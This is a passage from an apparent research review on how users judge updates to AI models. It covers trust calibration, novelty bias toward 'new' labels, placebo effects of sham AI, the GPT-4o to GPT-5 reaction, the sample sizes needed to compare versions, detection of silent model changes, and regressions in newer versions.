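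The relationship may also depend on what people think they are delegating to. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), operators could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to a supposed person who was actually the same controller. Trust guided delegation in both cases, but less strongly when operators thought they were delegating to a person. Users who treat a conversational agent as a colleague might show the weaker relationship, though the experiment did not test this.

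### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See add a third property, specificity, to calibration and resolution. Calibration can improve without any change in trust. If a user expects her agent to get 90 tasks in 100 right and it gets 75 right, she overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. An update that raised its accuracy to 90% would make her trust well calibrated even if she had learned nothing.

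Trust can be right on average and still have poor resolution. A user might estimate that three versions get 73%, 75% and 77% of tasks right when they actually get 60%, 75% and 90%. Her estimates are in the right order, but they span only 4 points, while the versions' actual accuracy spans 30.

Specificity concerns which part of the system, and which period, a user's trust refers to. If an update leaves an agent's reliability at 95% on documents but lowers it from 95% to 61% on spreadsheets, a user who gives it equal amounts of both will see 78% overall. If she expects 78% on everything, she is well calibrated to the whole system but wrong by 17 points about each part. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. Low temporal specificity means that trust follows only the long-run record. If an agent's reliability is 90% for four weeks and 70% in the week after an update, the average is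 86%, so a user who relies on the average overrates the current version by 16 points.

Operators in the plants showed some functional specificity, since a fault in one controller did not lower their trust in similar but independent ones. But those controllers existed side by side, whereas a new version usually replaces the old one under the same name, so users have less reason to judge the two separately.

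### How trust falls and recovers

Trust often falls faster than it returns. The equation above cannot produce this pattern because it is linear. In it, removing a fault raises trust exactly as fast as introducing the fault lowered it. Lee and See report that trust did not fully recover when an automatic controller became more reliable. They suggest that operators who had taken over by hand could no longer see how well the controller was working. Riley, in a comment to Raeth and Reising, expected a pilot who could do a task by hand to turn failed automation off quickly and back on more slowly.

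A poor start can also prevent people from recognising an improvement. In experiments by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or orange squares, when the ratio was 51 to 49. An aid recommended an answer before each of 300 trials. Its accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Participants knew that its accuracy might vary, but nobody told them when it changed or whether any answer was right.

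Trust fell in both groups. It fell after a delay among people whose aid was getting worse. People whose aid was getting better kept losing trust in it even though their own answers became more accurate, which suggests that they were still taking some of its advice. A later group of 49 started with an aid that was right 70% of the time, and their trust rose as it improved.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that developers should make automation reasonably reliable before people start using it. That seems sensible, but the lack of feedback probably contributed to the result. In the first block, people trusted the 70% aid less than others trusted the 50% aid, so their ratings can hardly have reflected the aids' accuracy. The groups that started at 70% and 50% also came from separate experiments, with no random assignment between them.

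Other studies found that trust recovered fully. Jieun Lee's review describes driving experiments in which trust returned after a failure once people had more experience of the automation working. In one, a rare request for the driver to take over lowered trust only briefly. Recovery therefore seems to depend on people continuing to use the system and being able to see that it works.

A visible failure damages trust more when expectations are high. According to Lee and See, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they discover that it is not. This makes false acceptance of an update less likely. A user who expects a nearly perfect new version may reject a real improvement after one bad result, and once she goes back to the old version she cannot see the new one do well. The same theory can therefore predict too much rejection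 or too much acceptance, depending on whether the failure is visible. She is likely to stop trusting an agent that deletes a file in front of her, but she will keep trusting one that gets a figure wrong in a spreadsheet she does not open.

### Five predictions about updates

Users should accept more bad updates when checking is costly or competes with other work. Suppose a user keeps the new version unless she finds a fault, and each test task has a probability $q$ of exposing a bad update, independently of the others. After $n$ tests, her chance of accepting a bad update is

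$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.2$, the chance of false acceptance is 11% after ten tests and 51% after three. A user busy with other work is likely to stop at three. The prediction that she will accept more bad updates depends on her keeping the new version by default. If she kept the old version until she had enough evidence for the new one, less testing would make her reject more good updates instead.

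A long good record should make users more likely to miss faults in the successor, because rising trust and declining checking reinforce each other. John Lee's fourth experiment supports the link between trust and checking, since operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust. If trust carries over to the new version, users will start out checking it less than its own record justifies. Lee and See add that trust can then keep growing even if faults occasionally occur.

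The space-capsule experiment counts against this prediction, since a longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. But an alarm prompted every check in that experiment, so the prediction may still hold for regressions that occur without an alert. It should fail for obvious faults, which may stand out more against a good record.

Experts are probably not exempt. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Lee and See cite a study that repeated the 1993 monitoring experiment with highly experienced pilots and got the same result. Experts know more about the task, but like anyone else they can miss a fault when they are attending to something other than the automation. Familiarity may even increase reliance. In a study by Riley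 (1996), pilots trusted and used automation more than students did. Experts may still judge updates better than novices, because an expert who does look at the output may recognise an error that a novice would miss.

Experiencing a failure probably changes how users check automation more than a warning does. All the students in the capsule study had heard that the aid could be wrong, but those who had also seen it fail accepted fewer wrong diagnoses. The 2010 review also concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. So a user who lost a file to a bad update will probably check the next one more closely than a user who has only read that new versions may contain errors.

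What people are told about a system can still affect how they respond to it. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to later alarms, but in a study that Lee and See cite, a rumour that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the delay. Because the rumour was reassuring, the study doesn't show whether a warning could make people check more. The capsule experiment doesn't show this either, since it had no group without a warning.

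Finally, trust should lag behind a change in real performance. If an update lowers performance from 80% to 60% with no separate fault, trust in the equation eventually falls from 9.1 to 6.8, with 54% of the drop on the first trial and 92% by the fourth. This lag is short, but the calculation assumes that the decline shows on every trial, whereas most regressions affect only some tasks.

Suppose instead that the new version has a fault of size 3 on every tenth task and performance is otherwise unchanged. Trust drops to 6.9 each time the fault appears and recovers to 9.1 well before the next one. The fault is permanent, but she experiences it as a series of isolated failures. Her average trust falls by only 0.3 points, which is about right for the average quality of the work. But at the start of every tenth task, she fully trusts the agent to do something it no longer can. To avoid this, she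 would have to notice what the failures have in common, which the equation does not model.

### What the theory leaves open

The equation describes the level of trust in one system, but judging an update requires comparing two. A user may rate her trust in the new version at 8 without remembering whether she rated the old one at 7 or 9. She also has to decide whether each failure was caused by the update, the difficulty of the task or her own instructions, and the equation does not distinguish between these causes.

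The theory also leaves open what happens to trust at the moment of the update. Trust could carry over unchanged, as the prediction about long records assumes, fall back to the level the user would give an unfamiliar system, or jump because someone has told her that the new version is better. Lee and See allow for beliefs that people hold before they have any experience. In Muir and Moray's work, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with high trust in its purpose. But describing a machine's purpose is different from claiming that it has improved, and the experiment gives no estimate of how much such a claim would add to trust.

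The size of that starting belief matters most when results are hard to see. In the equation, an extra point of trust on the day of the update shrinks to 0.19 after three trials if the user can tell how each trial went. If she can't, the equation has no values for performance or faults, and the extra point may remain. She could then accept a bad update because she assumed from the start that it was an improvement, even with plenty of time to test it and no record of good performance to reassure her. The pasteurisation experiments could not detect this because their operators never had to judge a new version.

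## The expectation that a new version is better

A user who learns that an update is ready probably has an opinion of it before trying it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) estimated how strong such opinions can be by asking people to compare products that differed in little more than their labels.

### Identical products with different labels

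Forty-eight people tried four pairs of products: computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked the same way but differed in superficial features such as colour and font, with one labelled "old" and the other "new". The researchers balanced the labels across colours and positions, so a liking for one colour could not produce an overall preference for the "new" version. In the pair where the label had the most effect, 77% of participants preferred the "new" product.

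If the people who ignored the label split evenly, the label decided the choice of about 54% of people, and the other 23% who picked the "new" version did so for other reasons. Some of the 54% may have noticed no difference and used the label to choose. The effect is still large. If the label improves people's impression of a product by a fixed amount, even when the two products really differ, the labelled vote would be even only if the new version were so much worse that 77% of people would reject it in an unlabelled comparison.

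Ratings differed less than preferences did. Participants rated the "new" search engine up to 7.1% higher than the identical "old" one. With the chatbots, participants rated the one they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. That figure compares preferred with unpreferred, not "new" with "old", so it doesn't measure the label's effect on ratings. The label may have affected ratings by influencing which chatbot people preferred, but people would rate a favourite more highly whatever their reason for choosing it.

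The label had modest effects on performance, mostly on errors. People missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2% fewer errors with the "new" keyboard, perhaps because they took more care. Measuring one's own accuracy is therefore a better test than relying on impressions, but the label can still affect the result.

Politeness could explain some of the preference. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Dell and colleagues in which people favoured whichever of two identical options they thought the researcher had made. Participants in Ma and colleagues' experiment may have assumed that the "new" products were the researchers' own. A user alone with her agent has no researcher to please, but she usually sees more than a one-word label, since release notes list improvements and reasons to believe in them. The experiment also covered only first use, and Ma and colleagues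 cite several studies in which enthusiasm for a new technology faded. A user who must choose between two versions on the day of the update may be choosing when the bias is strongest.

An earlier experiment, reported by Fortune (2015), described a system as both "new" and "artificial intelligence". People played two rounds of a video game. The researchers told them that a random generator had chosen the first map and that a new AI system had matched the second to their skill. Players much preferred the second round and thought its difficulty was different, although the two rounds were the same. Practice might have explained this, because the "AI" round always came second, but the preference appeared again when new participants played only one round each.

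### Expecting a model to correct itself

Some people expect a system to improve even when nobody has mentioned a new version. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments with 180 people each. Participants watched a simple model sort 20 emails into "hockey" and "baseball". The first experiment used a weak model, which was 76.5% accurate on test emails and got five of the 20 wrong. The second used a strong model, which was 94.4% accurate and got two wrong.

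A third of the participants gave no corrective feedback. Another third confirmed or corrected each label, and the rest named the three words in each email that they thought the model should use. Half of each group also saw, as an explanation, the three words that had most influenced each of the model's decisions. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would incorporate it after the twentieth email. Everyone then predicted how well the model would do on another set of emails, from "much worse" to "much better".

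The researchers did not change the model during the experiments. Afterwards, they applied each person's feedback to see what it would have done.

| Corrective feedback | Share expecting the weak model to improve | Actual gain, weak model | Actual gain, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words per email | 76.3% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| A label for each email | 59.3% | 7.1 points | 0.7 points |
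| None | 47% | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the only statistically significant difference was between people who named words and people who gave no feedback. Explanations made no significant difference in either experiment, although the researchers had thought a model that could explain its mistakes might seem able to learn from them.

People who gave feedback and expected the model to improve were right, on average. Those who gave none had no grounds to expect an improvement, because the model had received nothing to learn from. Only 13% of them cited the lack of feedback as a reason, while 28% thought the model would learn from its mistakes. One wrote that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

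Smith-Renner and colleagues also showed participants four emails and asked how the model would now label them. Two were emails that the model had already sorted, one correctly and one wrongly, and the other two closely resembled emails it had sorted. Of those who had given no feedback, 53% expected the model to get its earlier mistake right. Some may simply have given the correct answer instead of predicting the model's, so 53% could be too high. Hardly anyone predicted a regression. Participants made 356 predictions about emails that the model had labelled correctly or that resembled such emails, and in only four did they expect an error. (The paper gives the total as 712, which is the number of predictions about all four emails.)

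People's expectations also depended very little on how much the model could improve. On a scale where 4 meant no change, the average expectation was 5.2 for the weak model and 5.0 for the strong one, although feedback improved the weak model seven to ten times as much. The comparison is rough because the scale was coarse and the two experiments used different people, but it suggests that users expect about the same modest improvement from a system with many faults as from one with few.

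### Whether use corrects the expectation

The people in those experiments never saw an updated model, and seeing one might have corrected their expectations. To test whether experience has this effect, other researchers have used sham AI, telling people that an AI is helping them when there is none.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words. In one experiment, they recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 75. Each person attempted 40 puzzles without help and 40 with a sham AI that supposedly read their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. On average, participants expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved about 24.5 and 24.3. They therefore predicted their score with the AI almost exactly but underestimated how well they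 would do alone.

After forty attempts at the puzzles in each condition, participants rated their performance lower than before in both, but they still believed they had done better with the AI. The effect was somewhat smaller than before (0.45 against 0.64), though the gap in ratings had not narrowed significantly.

In their other experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people and analysed data from 255, each in one condition. One group was told that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They could have checked this by watching whether the next puzzle got easier after a mistake, but they still rated their performance higher than the control group rated its own, and agreed more that the puzzles had adapted to them. Both groups solved about 71% of the puzzles. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations in this experiment, so an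 impressive description does not always do so.

Kosch and colleagues suggest that participants gave more weight to an easy puzzle that happened to follow a mistake than to the cases where nothing adapted. A user who has read that her agent now checks files before editing them could make the same error, noticing when it checks and overlooking when it doesn't.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations instead. They tested 66 people on identifying briefly shown letters and analysed 64. Each person did 200 trials with a sham AI supposedly switched on and 200 with it off. Half read that the AI improved performance, and the others read that it was unreliable, made performance worse and raised stress. Both groups were optimistic, and the two descriptions had no clear effect on how many correct answers people expected to get. Participants'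 estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct answers with the AI and 130 without. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% with it and 89.4% without, a difference of fewer than two answers in 200.

Some participants may not have read the warning closely. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave everyone the negative description and analysed data from 90 people. Those who had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing no longer expected more right answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster with it and to do slightly better overall. The others expected about 20 more right answers. A release note that describes faults may therefore correct only part of a user's expectation, and only if she reads and understands it.

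The sham-AI studies are only indirect evidence about updates, because they compare AI with no AI. A user comparing two versions of an agent knows that both are AI, so a general belief that AI helps doesn't favour the new one. The studies are more useful as evidence that people can keep an expectation even after a fair test of it.

### Belief about change and deference to output

Automation bias requires an output that users can defer to, but a label can lead them to form a belief about a change before the new version has produced anything. Ma and colleagues found a preference for "new" versions across devices, including mice, which give no advice to defer to. Users can also think poorly of a system and still assume that its next version will be better. In the first email experiment, participants' trust in the weak model averaged 4.1 out of 7, close to neutral, yet on average they expected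 it to improve.

Automation bias and the expectation of improvement affect judgement differently. A user who skips her checks has less evidence, so her sensitivity falls. A user who expects improvement may gather plenty of evidence but need less of it before she answers "it improved", which is a response bias. More time for testing should help the first user considerably, but it may do little for the second if she interprets the tests in light of her expectations.

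A favourable belief about an AI system can still lead users to defer to it. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students a practice job interview. The students later rated some of their own answers for conciseness and anxiety. They then read a description of an AI system, saw its supposed scores for those answers, and rated the answers again. Trained researchers had actually produced the scores. Half the students read about a "basic" model that a graduate student had built from 150 interview transcripts, and the others read about an "advanced" neural network from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles.

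Students who read the "advanced" description gave ratings closer to the system's and moved their earlier ratings further towards the system's. They were also more willing to apply its advice. Their stated trust was not significantly higher, but with 21 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate difference. A questionnaire about trust might therefore miss that an update notice had made users more deferential.

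Chu and colleagues did not plant any wrong scores, so the students who followed the system did not necessarily make commission errors. The descriptions also differed in several respects, so the result could come from Meta's name, the size of the training data or the word "advanced". But if a notice about a "more advanced" version has the same effect, users will accept more of what the new version produces, including the errors that would have revealed a regression. Older research on automation predicts fairly well that people who believe a system is better will accept more of its output, but it does not predict that they will believe a new version is better.

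### When the expectation is reasonable

If most updates help, a user should expect the next one to help. How far she should lean that way depends on the share of updates that help, $p$, and on the harm from each kind of error. The likelihood ratio of an impression is how many times more probable it is after a helpful update than after an unhelpful one. She should accept the update if

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{harm from accepting a bad update}}{\text{harm from rejecting a good one}}$$

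If the two sets of impressions are normally distributed with equal spread, the best criterion $c$ is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by $d'$. Ana, who judged 100 updates in the earlier example, had a $d'$ of 0.76 and a $c$ of −0.90. With equal harms, her criterion would be best if about two-thirds of updates helped. Only 60% of her updates helped, so the best $c$ was −0.53. She was right to lean towards "improved" but leaned too far.

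The table gives the best criterion for someone with Ana's sensitivity when both errors do equal harm.

| Share of updates that help | Best criterion | Good updates accepted | Bad updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.11 | 23% | 7% |
| 50% | 0 | 65% | 35% |
| 80% | −1.82 | 99% | 93% |

When 80% of updates help, a user with weak evidence should accept nearly all updates, including 93% of the bad ones. A high rate of false acceptance therefore doesn't by itself show that she is biased. But if accepting a bad update does four times as much harm as missing a good one, the best criterion in the last row returns to zero, and she should accept only 35% of the bad updates.

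Her expectation is mistaken if she bases $p$ on the wrong kind of update. Years of phone and browser updates may have taught her that new versions usually work, but companies normally test those before release. An agent that retrains itself on one person's complaints may not be tested in a comparable way. Whether she is right to expect a system to learn from use also depends on the system. That expectation was wrong for the email classifier, but an agent like the one in *OpenClaw-RL* does learn from users' replies. This learning does not guarantee an improvement.

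She can also count her expectation twice. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that an update helped, which is odds of 4 to 1, and her tests show no difference between the versions. If that result is equally likely after good and bad updates, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. But if she scores the new version's work generously because it is new, and then treats the scores as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 8 to 1 and she is 89% sure. The higher ratings for the "new" search engine suggest that people do score this way.

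### Users who think the new version is worse

Some users have reacted to updates with hostility. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and compared talking to GPT-5 with talking to a "Ph.D-level expert". Fortune (2025) reported that many users resented losing the older models and that some found the new one "cold" or "blunt". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the older models had disappeared from users' accounts without a transition period, and that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

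*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 13% expressed dependence on the model for work and 27% an emotional attachment to it. Users described GPT-5 as a regression, less creative and less reliable for complex professional tasks. Because the posts came from a campaign, they cannot show how common this view was among all users, but they show that a company's claim of improvement does not persuade everyone.

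These users differed from the participants in the label experiment, who had no history with the "old" products and lost nothing by preferring the "new" ones. Many GPT-4o users had learned its quirks and built prompts and working routines around it, so they lost something when GPT-5 replaced it, even if GPT-5 was more capable.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational assessment of lost capability. Some of the comments in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) fit that interpretation, including one from a user who had cried all morning. But another user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself, which is a claim about capability. Attachment also doesn't make a judgement wrong, because the value of an update depends on what the user wants from the model. For someone who mainly wanted warmth, a model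 that reasoned better but felt colder could be a failed update.

Whether GPT-5 really was colder is a separate question. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* measured this, which no published study known to its authors had done, and found that empathy had not changed. If that finding is right, users who missed GPT-4o's empathy were reacting to something else, possibly its tone.

Complaints about GPT-5's launch had some basis in fact. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the component that chooses between models broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People who tried it that day could have judged it accurately and still been wrong about the version running a day later. GPT-5's result also surprised Scale AI, which ranks models by users' preferences in real conversations. Scale AI concluded that gains on capability tests do not translate directly into preference. GPT-5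 could therefore have done better on the tests, as OpenAI claimed, even though some users liked it less.

An informal website let people compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. VentureBeat reported that only a slight majority of the results people posted favoured one model. People chose whether to post, and the site used GPT-5 without its extended reasoning, so this is weak evidence about which model was better. But the close split suggests that the difference between single answers was smaller than either OpenAI's claims or the protests implied.

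High expectations may even have made the reaction worse. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which people read good, neutral or bad ratings of a game before playing it. Good ratings raised people's own ratings of an enjoyable game but lowered their ratings of an unenjoyable one. A promise of expert-level ability could likewise raise users' opinion of an update whose faults are hard to see and lower their opinion of one that visibly fails on the first day.

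## How well people can tell two versions apart by using them

A user who expects too much of an update usually can't correct herself by trying the new version, because trying it gives her very little evidence. Even someone with no bias who judges every result correctly needs far more tasks to compare two versions than most people would set.

### How many tasks a fair comparison takes

Suppose that an update raises an agent's success rate from $p_1 = 0.80$ to $p_2 = 0.85$, and that a user tries each version on different tasks. A standard formula gives the number of tasks she needs per version:

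$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl(p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.1275)}{0.0025} \approx 900$$

The 1.96 limits her risk of reporting a difference between two equally good versions to 5%. The 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the real difference (80% power). At ten tasks a day, she would need three months with each version. Larger differences take far fewer tasks to detect, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. If the update lowered the success rate from 80% to 60%, about 80 tasks per version would be enough.

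She can save effort by giving both versions the same tasks. Suppose they disagree on 15% of tasks, with the new version fixing 10% and regressing on 5%. Only these tasks help her choose between the versions, and the formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\times 0.15}{0.0025} \approx 470$$

She now needs 940 runs in total instead of 1,800. But she has to do every task twice, which few people would do in ordinary work.

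A more realistic trial might use 20 tasks per version. The better version should then succeed on 17 and the worse on 16. If the tasks differ, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20\times0.2875}\approx 2.4$, so chance can easily reverse a lead of one. The worse version comes out ahead when the better one's lead is −1 or lower. Scores are whole numbers, so the cut-off goes halfway between −1 and 0. It lies (−0.5 − 1)/2.4 = −0.63 standard deviations from the expected lead, and about 26% of a normal curve falls below that point. Exact calculations give the same figure:

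| Result of 20 tasks per version | Different tasks | Same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better version scores higher | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Tie | 15.3% | 20.5% |
| Worse version scores higher | 26.4% | 18.4% |

If the new version is worse, a user who tries different tasks and keeps the new version unless it scores lower will still keep it about 42% of the time. This happens even without automation bias, inattention or a liking for new things.

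Her results are still some evidence of whether the update helped. Suppose updates either raise the success rate from 80% to 85% or lower it from 85% to 80%. The average gap between the scores is then +1 or −1, and her sensitivity, $d'$, is 2/2.4 = 0.83, slightly better than Ana's 0.76 in the earlier example. But evidence this weak should seldom change her mind if she has good reason to expect an improvement.

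### Noticing that a model has changed

Users may not know there are two versions to compare. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies of deployed models that changed substantially, often without notice to users.

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice such changes. They recruited 252 people online, and each did eight searches with a face-recognition system. In each search, participants saw an old portrait, usually of an American Civil War soldier, and looked through a ranked list of similar faces for other photos of the same person. They then rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100 and, from the second search onwards, said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous search. The software chose at random between a 2017 and a 2021 Microsoft model, and participants were not told which they were using.

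The models differed a great deal. The new model found an average of 76% of the correct matches for the 20 portraits in the experiment, compared with 54% for the old one. It also returned about 20 faces per search, down from 378.

Participants made 1,764 comparisons between one search and the next, and 48.87% of their answers were correct.

| | Answered "different" | Answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
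| Model had changed | 56.98% | 43.02% |
| Model had not changed | 61.62% | 38.38% |

If "different" after a real change counts as a hit, and "different" without one as a false alarm, the pooled rates give

$$d' = z(0.5698) - z(0.6162) = 0.176 - 0.296 = -0.12$$

$$c = -0.5\,(0.176+0.296) = -0.24$$

The negative $d'$ means that participants reported a change slightly more often when there had been none than when there had been one. The value is small enough to treat as zero, especially since each person gave seven answers, which are not independent. The negative $c$ means that participants leaned towards answering "different".

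Mohanty and colleagues report that participants were significantly better at identifying a change than at recognising that the model had stayed the same. Participants' tendency to answer "different" explains this result. They gave that answer about 59% of the time, and someone who did so at random would identify 59% of the changes but only 41% of the cases without one.

### Why the ratings were better than the answers

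The same participants rated the new model's accuracy at 33.62 on average and the old model's at 18.32. They did not know which model they were rating, so a preference for new versions cannot explain the difference. Their ratings therefore contained information about the models that their answers about changes did not.

One reason is that an average over roughly a thousand searches per model reveals a small difference that a single pair of searches seldom shows. The reported test result implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, so the 15-point difference between the models was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen search with the new model would get a higher rating than one with the old model only about 58% of the time.

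Asking participants whether the model had changed also made poor use of their ratings. They tended to answer "different" when their accuracy ratings for the two searches were far apart. (The paper's methods section gives the coefficient for this result the opposite meaning, but this reading makes more sense.) Ratings could be far apart because one portrait was harder than the other. If ratings are normally distributed and independent, someone who answers "different" whenever two ratings differ by more than 40 points will do so about 62% of the time, whether or not the model has changed. Ignoring which rating was higher discards most of the useful information in the ratings.

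Judging an update requires saying which direction the change went, so the experiment's detection rate probably understates how well people can do it. But 58% is only slightly better than guessing, even though the two models were four years apart.

Participants also overlooked a much better clue, the number of faces each search returned, which was displayed on the comparison screen. In the benchmark, the old model returned more than 20 faces for 18 of the 20 portraits, and the new model did so for only three. A simple rule based on this number would have identified the model most of the time, yet differences in the number had no significant effect on participants' answers. Neither did differences in waiting time, although the researchers had added a 12-second delay to some searches. Nobody had told participants which differences to look for. Users of an AI agent may likewise have evidence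 on the screen that would distinguish two versions and not know that it matters.

The better model helped people somewhat. When the results contained at least one correct match, participants found 62.6% of the matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one. They were no more precise with the new model, and they accepted about as many false matches when no correct one was available. The percentages understate the benefit because they leave out searches in which the model returned no correct match. In the benchmark, that happened for eight portraits with the old model and four with the new. Participants also spent about 17 seconds less on each search with the new model. The model therefore affected their behaviour and results even though they could not tell when it had changed.

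Software can be better than people at detecting a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats detection as a statistical test of whether a model's parameters have changed, using only its answers to queries. But such a test does not show whether the change was an improvement. *You've Changed* (2025), which describes another detection method, acknowledges that knowing only that a model has changed has limited value in many cases.

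### Experienced users with both versions

The participants in the online experiment were new to the task and did only eight searches. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten active users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying Civil War portraits, to keep a diary for two weeks. These users already knew the old model. Each investigated ten portraits and could switch between the "old" and "new" models on the same portrait.

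The ten participants preferred the new model for 54 portraits, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Seven of the ten favoured the new model overall. This looks better than the guesswork in the online experiment, and participants saw both models' results for the same portrait, so unequal difficulty wasn't a problem. But the labels told them which model was new, which can produce a preference on its own. The diaries also don't show how often the preferred model gave the more accurate results.

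Some users had good reasons to prefer the less accurate model. One enjoyed searching through a long list in which the right face might be "buried way down the results page". For that user, the update could fail under the definition in the first section, which depends on what the user values.

The diaries also contain conflicting explanations of how the models worked. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one took in a wider range of features. Two found the old model slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. One decided the new model could read words written on the photos. These users could not work out what had changed, even though they had direct access to both models and had years of experience with such images or at least some familiarity with the site.

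### Being told about an upgrade

*How does variation in AI performance affect trust in AI-infused systems* describes an experiment in which 27 people each gave a car's voice-control system three batches of ten commands, such as to open a window or play music. Between batches, the researchers told them that the system had been upgraded. The system was simulated, and the researchers set the share of correct responses in each batch at 50%, 70% or 90%. Of the nine possible steps between consecutive batches, three raised accuracy, three lowered it and three left it the same.

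After each batch, participants estimated the share of correct responses and answered a questionnaire about trust. Their estimates were related to the current version's accuracy (p = 0.049), but the change in accuracy from the previous version had no significant effect on the estimates.

The result for trust is harder to interpret because the paper reports it inconsistently. The text reports that trust in the second and third versions rose with participants' *estimates* of the current version's accuracy. The results table and the matching figure's caption give the same test statistic, F = 4.22, but list *actual* accuracy as the predictor. Since the table and figure agree, the text is probably wrong. If so, this test does not support the researchers' conclusion that perceived performance influenced trust more strongly than actual performance. Under either reading, the change in accuracy had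 no significant effect by itself.

A separate analysis did use participants' estimates, and found that the better they thought the previous version had been, the less a perceived change affected their trust in the current one. So a change from 50% to 70% might affect trust more than one from 70% to 90%, although the study is too small for us to be confident of this.

These results fit the earlier theory of trust, but ten commands were too few for most of the comparisons to be reliable. By the formula above, distinguishing 50% from 90% takes about 17 commands per version, and distinguishing 70% from 90% takes about 59. With only 27 people, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of change. The researchers did not report whether participants thought each upgrade had helped, so the study gives no rate of false acceptance, even though a third of the possible steps made the system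 worse.

### Comparing with a remembered version

The new version usually replaces the old one, so the user has to compare it with what she remembers of the old one. Even if she remembers exactly how satisfied she was, her standards may have changed since then.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". They used only models whose versions had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of 17.1%. Among 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, the better model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that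 chose a winner.

Votes from the same network address also became harsher, so a change in who voted does not explain the trend. Chen and colleagues also checked for changes in the language, difficulty and type of prompts, and the trend remained. They could not read the prompts, so they may have missed some change in what people asked. They favour the explanation that people came to expect more as AI in general improved.

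A user who gave the old version 8 out of 10 last spring might now give the same work a 7. If she gives the new version a 7, she may conclude that the update made the work worse, even though the quality hasn't changed. This error offsets the preference for new versions, so the two could partly cancel out. Comparing both versions on the same day avoids this error, since the votes for the better model did not drift in the same way.

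### Regressions in versions that score better

An average success rate can hide regressions, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions of several models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with those given by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the passages that the older version had graded correctly.

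Some newer versions were worse overall, and whether an update helped could depend on the instructions. On one set of passages, exact agreement with people fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini when the model graded each passage directly. When the model first answered a list of questions about the passage, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Two users who gave the models the same passages with different instructions could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about this update. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar reversals in essay scoring. Agreement with human scores rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and then fell from 4.5 to 4.6.

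Users would find regressions more easily if they could guess where to look. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether regressions could be predicted in open models, whose internal calculations they could inspect. On one set of short programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each newer version failed on 10 to 17 of those. The regressions were not simply the problems that were hardest for the old version. Low confidence in the old version's answer predicted regressions fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but much less consistently on code. No other measure worked across all tasks and updates. Users have even less information for predicting regressions, because they see only the outputs.

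### How a more accurate update can lower performance

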